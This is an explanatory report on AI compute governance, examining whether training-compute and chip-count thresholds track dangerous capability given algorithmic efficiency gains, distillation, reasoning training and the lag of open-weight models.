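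A threshold in FLOP applies to a training run wherever the chips are, but a run split across smaller clusters can escape a threshold based on cluster size, or monitoring that covers only large data centers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) discusses an international agreement that would rely on such monitoring, and lists distributed training among the developments that could undermine it. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters too, but Barnett warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

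## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Even an exact figure for training compute would not show how capable a model is, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute a given level of capability requires. To measure an improvement, researchers compare an older way of training with a newer one:

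> efficiency gain = FLOP the older method needs ÷ FLOP the newer method needs, for the same capability

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become nine times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 9×10^25 FLOP, because a developer using 2024 methods would need that much to train an equally good model. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, so Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

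Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model can be trained to the same performance with fewer operations. It is separate from hardware efficiency, which is the number of operations a dollar buys, and from MFU. Doubling MFU halves the length of a run but doesn't change the number of FLOP it takes. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* separates the three for GPT-2. OpenAI spent an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672 in 2024. The price of an operation had fallen about tenfold, and Karpathy needed about a third as many operations. That leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, which Gundlach attributes mostly to higher MFU, though the cost data are rough enough that the true factor could be close to 1. Only the threefold saving in operations is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. A count in H100-equivalents would reflect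 the better hardware but not that saving.

### How researchers estimate the gain

Within a family of models that share the same methods and data, every tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same amount of capability, so plotting capability against the logarithm of compute gives a nearly straight line. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute, which moves the line to the left. The distance it moves is the efficiency gain.

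Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the line as

> capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated the annual gain in four steps:

1. They combined 1,324 test results, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into one capability score for each model.
2. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168.
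3. They used that *k* to work out *b* for the most capable models at each date. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. They converted the rise into a saving in compute: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But the estimate depends heavily on *k*, which is derived from only twelve Llama models. If *k* is low, extra compute explains little of the improvement in AI models, so the estimated contribution of better methods is larger. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20×. The full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

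A simpler approach, which doesn't need *k*, is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Its weakness is that one or two unusual models can determine the whole trend.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. Policy researchers often round the annual rate to 3×. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the rounded rate to calculate that a model requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

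The figure is widely cited but uncertain. It covers only pre-training, and Epoch AI gives its 95% confidence interval as 1.5× to 64×. The 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low, and Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Ho's best guess is now 10× a year for all of training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

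Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates of about 3× or 4× a year and argues that they have little to do with each other. One of them measures the cost of running models, not training them.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate in common use. It applies the simpler approach to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. The compute needed to reach a given level of the index fell 16-fold each year at the median across levels, and about 60-fold in a weighted average.

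As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. That pace would cut the training compute needed by about 40× a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it reasons at length before it answers.

Scher measured the fall in compute needed to match capabilities that some model had already reached. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues measured progress at the frontier, meaning how much further the best developers can get with a fixed amount of compute. Catching up should be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy methods and can train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an old capability without helping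 anyone go beyond it. A 60-fold annual fall in the compute needed to catch up therefore doesn't mean that the leaders' effective compute grows 60-fold a year.

The frontier rate determines how soon someone first trains a model that reaches a fixed level of danger, and the catch-up rate determines how quickly others can do the same.

### Where the gains come from

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models don't look that different. Researchers disagree about the main cause of the efficiency gains.

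In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) attributes algorithmic progress mainly to better data. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend a lot on this data; Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much newer data and newer training recipes each reduce the compute needed for a given score. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public dataset, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, together they would cut it by a factor of 44, but the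 newest recipe and newest data combined cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57× a year. The gains therefore seem to overlap, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent.

Data quality may matter less at the frontier, because small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while large ones can absorb it and still benefit from the extra data. Patel and Han also point out that many changes in model design keep very large runs stable, which lets developers use more compute, and were never meant to save FLOP. Gundlach is skeptical because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times over, so part of the apparent gain from better data comes from using more data and repeating it less. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

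Retraining models with older designs points to another explanation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) undid well-known improvements one at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. With all the tested improvements, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, which is far short of a factor of 22,000.

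But the advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. To reach a higher standard of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. In a scaling law, a model's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute and α measures how quickly the error falls. If the new method has a larger α than the old one,

> efficiency gain ∝ *C*^(1 − α_old ÷ α_new)

and the gain keeps growing as developers use more compute. If the two values of α are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale.

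Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the large runs of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from better balancing model size and the amount of data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×. However, the largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers projected their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also didn't test data or post-training.

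Today's mixture-of-experts Transformers appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, simply because developers keep making them bigger. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. If these estimates are right, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, and an "effective compute" figure means little without the reference model and the scale.

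Followers can also get better methods by copying them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4×10^24 FLOP, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as much. Copying reduces the resources needed to catch up but doesn't advance the frontier.

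### From 32,500 chips to 3,600, or to nine

Take a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today. At the baseline of 90 days and 40% utilization, a developer needs about 32,500 H100s to train a model with it. If the required compute falls by a factor *r* each year, then after two years the developer needs 32,500 ÷ *r*² of the same chips:

| Fall in compute per year | Basis | H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|
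| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small experiments | 13,200 |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | 7,400 |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), rounded | 3,600 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 900 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 325 |
| 16× | Scher, median for catching up | 127 |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average for catching up | 9 |

If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, the run would take 1.1×10^25 FLOP after two years. It would no longer come near the American threshold of 10^26, and within a couple more months it would also drop below the European one. At 60× a year, it would take 2.8×10^22 FLOP after the same two years, less than 1% of what Reflection used to pre-train Beam. Nine H100s would be enough for a run of that size, and they would fit in two ordinary servers.

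The figure of nine chips is highly suspect, mainly because one extreme result raised the 60× average behind it. At one of the nine levels that Scher averaged, the compute requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, which would reduce 32,500 chips to a tiny fraction of one chip in two years. Without that level, the weighted average drops from about 60× to about 25×. The trend at that level began with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability. Rohin Shah, one of the Rosetta Stone researchers, objected that such models distort the result. When Scher excluded Grok 3 and another large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the average was still 44× and the median 16×, so these two models alone don't explain the fast progress.

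Nobody has observed the compute requirement falling 60-fold a year for two years. Scher could follow most of the higher capability levels for only seven to twelve months. At the three levels with more than two years of data, the requirement fell by 9× to 16× a year. Some of those rates are probably too high, because the data contain few models weaker than GPT-4 from before 2023. GPT-4 therefore counts as the first model to reach low levels that models trained with less compute had probably reached already. The level closest to GPT-4's actual score gives a rate of 8.6× a year, which would reduce the requirement to about 440 chips after two years.

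Scher's figures also generally leave out the compute used for post-training and for training any stronger model that the follower learned from. Newer models may have had more practice on the kinds of questions in the tests, too, so an equal score might not mean equal ability. Scher doesn't expect the 60× rate to continue and forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. For one level, Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold in a year.

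The slower rates are also uncertain. Most of the historical gain may have come from adopting Transformers and balancing model size against data, changes that a 10^26 FLOP run today already includes. Further progress at 3× a year would then require new discoveries or better data, and a small developer might not benefit from discoveries that help only at large scale. However, the experiments behind the lowest rates leave out reinforcement learning, which has brought many of the recent gains.

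A chip threshold could fail even if this run never becomes possible on nine chips. If the number of chips it needs fell 3× a year, a rule covering clusters of at least 10,000 H100s would miss it after about 13 months. Barnett says governments would have to keep lowering compute thresholds as efficiency improved. The approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

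### Whether the ranking by chips survives

A defender of chip counts can answer that the leading developers use the better methods too. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, makes this point about DeepSeek-V3, which matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. The paper argues that researchers use such savings to train larger models as well as to train the same models more cheaply, so having more computing power remains an advantage.

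Suppose a leader has 100,000 H100s and a follower has 10,000. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they can perform 3.1×10^26 and 3.1×10^25 FLOP respectively. If both become three times as efficient each year and neither buys another chip, after two years their effective compute is 2.8×10^27 and 2.8×10^26 FLOP. The leader still has ten times as much, but the follower now has almost three times the effective compute needed for a capability that initially required 10^26 FLOP, which was out of its reach at the start. Chip counts therefore still rank the two correctly, but a fixed number of chips does not remain a valid threshold for a given capability.

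The ranking holds only if better methods help leaders and followers about equally. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their models, and can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the leader would have made further progress. Learning from a leader's outputs favors followers the most. Ho thinks it could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but probably not close it, and leaders can keep their best models private.

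Gains that grow with scale would favor the leaders even more. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer that trains on a small budget has benefited much less from the past decade's discoveries than one that kept increasing its compute.

When two developers have similar numbers of chips, the one with fewer can easily train the better model if its methods are more efficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods particular to each company explain 14% to 34% of the variation in performance between language models, while progress shared by all developers explains only 3% to 10%. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 2.8 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, so SpaceXAI could have trained the better model if it had been three times as efficient as OpenAI. Ho thinks SpaceXAI's Grok models were inefficient for their size, though.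 A ranking by chips is much more reliable when one developer has ten or a hundred times as many as another.

A lasting gap in effective compute may not produce a lasting gap in what models can do. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a leader that increases its spending exponentially with a follower on a fixed budget, assuming that both benefit from the same improvements in methods and hardware. They prove that the gap always closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, because both developers eventually approach the maximum. On a measure without an upper limit, and with reasonably smooth growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task that a model can complete grows faster than that, so the leader stays ahead on this measure.

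A gap in effective compute that barely changes accuracy on a single step can greatly change success on a long task. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If the leading model gets 99% of steps right, a model with a ninetieth of its effective compute gets 98%. On a task with 100 steps that must all go right, the leading model succeeds 37% of the time and the other model 13%, assuming errors are independent.

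## From training compute to dangerous capability

A lead in effective compute matters for safety only if the leading model can do something dangerous that the others can't. Laws and policy papers differ on what counts as dangerous.

In the narrowest sense, a dangerous model is one that could directly help someone cause mass harm. Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use foundation models in roughly this sense. Its examples included models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

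Barnett uses a wider definition, because a weaker model can lead to a dangerous one. Besides directly dangerous models, it covers models that could substantially speed up their development, for instance by automating AI research, and models that someone could modify into either kind. Widening the definition can only lower the compute at which the first dangerous model appears.

It is hard to tell in advance what someone could turn a model into. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, both *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the two share a base model, and all of the improvement came from post-training. ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks that test whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. With a six-hour limit per task, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of them and GLM-5.3 solved 130. Z.ai writes that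 this ability "developed faster than we expected", so even the developer misjudged what its base model could become.

Someone who wants to use a dangerous model might download it, adapt a weaker one, steal the weights or pay for access instead of training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory on a single server with eight H200s. Counting large chip stocks may help identify who could train such a model, but it won't find everyone with one server.

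### Why equal compute gives unequal capability

*Reasoning training* is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In a 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably GPT-4o plus reasoning training. They guess that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They argue that GPT-4o's scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used that extra compute for more pre-training instead.

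| Models | Test | Before | After | Added training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 77% | probably under 10% of pre-training |
| GPT-4o and o1 | MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% | as above |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero, start and end of reasoning training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 10% | 71% | about 20% of pre-training |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench (cyberattacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | not disclosed |

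The DeepSeek case is the clearest because the base model is known. For comparison, the Llama-based formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues implies that 20% more ordinary training compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 1.2 ≈ 0.03, or about five weeks of progress in methods at the frontier. The gains in the table aren't due to training alone, because reasoning models also use more computation for each answer.

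In 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, a rate at which it could soon catch up with pre-training. It may already have done so in Reflection's Beam, where reinforcement learning made up between 46% and 78% of training compute, based on the utilization range that Denain and Wu give. Two models with the same total training compute can therefore have been trained very differently, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between a FLOP of pre-training and a FLOP of reasoning training.

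*Distillation* trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next word, while the text shows only which word came next. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's probabilities, but they can still train on its answers, as MiniMax reportedly did with Claude's.

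When one model is distilled from another, regulators typically count only the student's training run, even though the compute used to train the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

Developers also use compute to prepare for training. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, an unusually high share. The EU's rule counts this compute, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Neither counts the compute used to build *reward models*, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, though developers may generate millions of answers to build one. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

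The missing FLOP are probably a smaller part of this problem than better data and better scoring, which change how much the model learns from all the other computation. Adding 25% to a total rarely matters when the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

A user can get more out of a trained model by giving it tools or letting it work for longer. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, connects Claude to programming tools and makes it a much better coding assistant without further training. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research that measured how long the cybersecurity tasks that models could handle would take a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised the token limit from two million to ten million. This measure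 had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so five times as many tokens gave about the same gain as ten months of progress.

Longer inference does need chips. A few GPUs can run one copy of a model, but running thousands of copies at once takes a large cluster. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference, that much inference may be feasible only on clusters that governments already monitor. Chip counts could then help show who can use a model on a large scale, even if they don't show who can train it.

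In its essay, Epoch AI doubts that regulators can keep up just by lowering their thresholds from time to time, because developers keep adding new stages to training and nobody understands well how the stages combine. Lowering thresholds could be enough if pre-training were simply getting more efficient.

### How far open-weight models lag

The time between a closed model's release and that of an equally capable open-weight model shows how soon people without many chips can get the same capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (March) at 157 and GPT-5.5 (April) at 162. By October the best closed models had reached 171.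 Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched only a model released almost seven months before it, though AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests.

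The two results measure the gap differently, so they don't show that it widened again between summer and October. AISI compared release dates, while the Epoch AI researchers counted back from October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on a general index. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. A gap counted back from the current date grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

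It's also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. In spring 2026 Epoch AI put their average lag in general capability at four months, shorter than the October cyber figure. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was less far behind in cybersecurity than overall. According to CAISI, its overall abilities resembled those of a model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities resembled those of one from February 2026.

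Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models used for comparison. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. That time may be short. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

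Governments can't reverse a release either. Hugging Face, the website that hosts GLM-5.3, counted about 410,000 downloads in a month. Barnett argues that even an unreleased model would be hard to get rid of, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to another country.

### Biological models

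Models trained on protein or DNA sequences, which researchers use to design new molecules, need far less compute than frontier language models. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3, its 2024 protein model, with about 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the European threshold, and about 320 H100s could complete the training in 90 days at 40% utilization.

Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. About 32 H100s would reach that in 90 days. Thousands of organizations could own or rent that many, so counting chips would hardly narrow down who could train such a model. The European threshold applies to general-purpose models, so a model that handles only proteins would probably fall outside it whatever its size.

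Low training compute doesn't determine whether these models are dangerous. A user still has to know which molecule to look for and be able to make it in a laboratory. A general-purpose model might help more with those steps than a protein model would, so the two could be more dangerous together than either alone.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Regulators who use training compute to find dangerous models assume that compute predicts capability, that capability predicts risk, and that they can measure compute and keep the threshold at the right level. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputes all of these assumptions and concludes that current thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts many of the criticisms but argues that thresholds are still the best first filter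 available.

Hooker points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many weights. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Falcon's loss still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests. Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship between compute and capability holds for a given design and training method. A developer can't simply use less compute and expect an equally good model, whereas it might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

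Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Heim and Koessler largely concede this. They say compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. In a simple linear model where each step depends only on the one before, three correlations of 0.8 give an overall correlation of 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

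Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well others can defend themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents, although models had become much better at hacking. Polls of individuals would miss many attacks on companies, and three months is a short time. Still, the polls show that a jump in capability doesn't have to lead to an immediate jump in harm.

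Hooker adds that smaller models already cause harm, for example by producing toxic text or leaking private data. Heim and Koessler agree that a compute threshold is the wrong tool for those problems. They would address privacy through rules for all general-purpose models, and discrimination partly through rules for particular uses, such as hiring.

The two sides disagree most about measurement. Hooker considers the legal definitions of training compute so vague that developers could easily exploit them. Heim and Koessler call compute easy to measure and recommend counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Counting only pre-training was reasonable in 2024, but it can fail badly now. Beam's pre-training compute was below the European threshold, but reinforcement learning may have taken its total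 above it.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose fixing how thresholds are defined rather than abandoning them. Developers could stay below a threshold by building on existing models or shifting computation from training to inference, so they recommend that regulators count large amounts of fine-tuning and adjust for the training compute that other techniques save. This would close some gaps, but the adjustments rely on rough estimates, and they admit that the underlying experiments weren't designed for this purpose.

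Nobody in the dispute thinks a threshold should stay fixed forever. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, but falling prices are a reason to raise it, since a fixed threshold covers more and smaller developers every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Hooker proposes combining other measures of risk with a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentile of each year's models, so that the share covered doesn't keep growing. But if dangerous models came to need less compute while the largest training runs kept growing, a percentile threshold could rise too high to cover the dangerous ones.

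Heim and Koessler's best argument for compute thresholds is that training compute can be estimated before there is a model to test, early enough to improve security against theft. A cloud company can also check the figure without seeing the model. Testing a model directly reveals more about its risks. Regulators could then require tests only for models above the threshold and use the results to decide on further safeguards. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to change the metric as well as the cutoff.

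When a first filter catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because that model never gets the later tests. Reasoning training, distillation and heavy inference all make such misses more likely. DeepSeek's R1 would probably have fallen below the European threshold even though it was among the best reasoning models of its time. The case for the filter therefore depends on whether new dangers appear first in models above the threshold, which would give governments some warning before smaller models catch up.

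Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still current, argues that training compute is a guide to dangerous capability, because the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI also expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing where compute spending is highest. GPT-5 is a counterexample when compared only with GPT-4.5, which probably took more compute to train. But both came from OpenAI, which has one of the largest chip fleets in the world, so new capabilities may be easier to predict from a developer's total computing power than from the size of any one training run. In AISI's cyber tests, too, the most capable models have always been closed, and open-weight models have matched them only months later.

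## How far wrong a chip count can be, and what it still shows

A developer's total computing power is a useful guide only if the errors between a chip count and a training run stay small when they are combined. Suppose that companies A and B each own 100,000 H100s and train a model for 90 days. At full 16-bit speed, either fleet could perform

10^5 × 9.89×10^14 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 7.7×10^26 FLOP.

The companies use their chips very differently:

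| | Company A | Company B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in the run | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| MFU | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| Goodput | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Share of the fleet's peak that reaches the model | 19% | 1.2% | 16 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.5×10^26 | 8.9×10^24 | 16 |

Company A and company B have the same number of chips, but A passes the American threshold of 10^26 operations while B stays below the European threshold of 10^25.

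The share of chips in the run matters most. If company B put half of its chips into the run and changed nothing else, it would reach 4.4×10^25 FLOP. Raising only its MFU to 40% would take it to 2.4×10^25, and raising only its goodput to 95% would take it to 1.1×10^25.

The share of its chips that a developer uses for the run is the most important input and one of the least documented. The 10% and 50% shares are assumptions, because the evidence on how developers divide their chips comes mainly from the accounts of a few companies. The 90 days are also an assumption. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, Reflection measured the 77% goodput on Beam, and Meta measured about 95% on a 32,000-GPU job. The 95% figure is optimistic for the 50,000 chips in company A's run, but the run would still pass 10^26 at 80%. Both MFU values are within the range that developers have reported, although Epoch AI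 found utilization estimates for only 22 of the models in its analysis of training compute.

In this example every error points the same way, which is unusual. If the three ranges are independent 90% intervals and the errors are roughly lognormal, the combined range is a factor of

e^√((ln 5)² + (ln 2.7)² + (ln 1.2)²) ≈ 6.7,

or from 1.4×10^25 to 9.3×10^25 FLOP. Letting the length of the run vary from 30 to 180 days widens the range to a factor of about 14, from 8×10^24 to 1.1×10^26, so that it includes both thresholds. The errors are probably not independent, though. A company that stakes half its fleet on one run is likely to prepare it carefully, and that would make the range wider still.

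### Documented runs

Few developers publish the number of chips, the length of the training run and enough detail to calculate training compute. The table lists models whose developers do, along with larger models whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

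| Model | Chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | up to 16,384 H100s | at least 78 | 3.8×10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 57 | 3.3×10^24 | 133 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | – | – | 3.8×10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | – | – | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | – | – | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Trinity Large, 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 1.3×10^24 | – |
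| Beam, pre-training only, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 22 | 3.3×10^24 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | – | – | 9.7×10^24 | 150 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a strong model from a small cluster. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights processing each one:

6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

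Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, and no problem with the training itself forced DeepSeek to return to an earlier checkpoint. The whole run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, excluding earlier research and experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

GPU-hours were an excellent guide to training compute for these two models. Both runs achieved about 35% of their chips' 16-bit peak, so Llama took 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 and used 11.5 times as much compute. But DeepSeek-V3 has the higher ECI score, although Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for the two overlap. Almost all the error in judging DeepSeek-V3 by its hardware therefore came from inferring capability from compute.

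The number of chips alone is a much worse guide. Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, was trained on 2,048 B300s, the same number of chips as DeepSeek-V3. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of experts with 13 billion active weights. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took only 40% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, even though each chip was more than twice as fast. The run was shorter, and if a B300 has the same peak speed as the chips in Beam's cluster, training used only about 10% of that peak. Lucas Atkins of Arcee told VentureBeat that Nvidia's older Hopper chips could have trained the model in two to three months. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, an early version of Trinity Large scored 75.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9%.

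Beam's pre-training took the same amount of compute as DeepSeek-V3, on a cluster with about seven times the peak speed.

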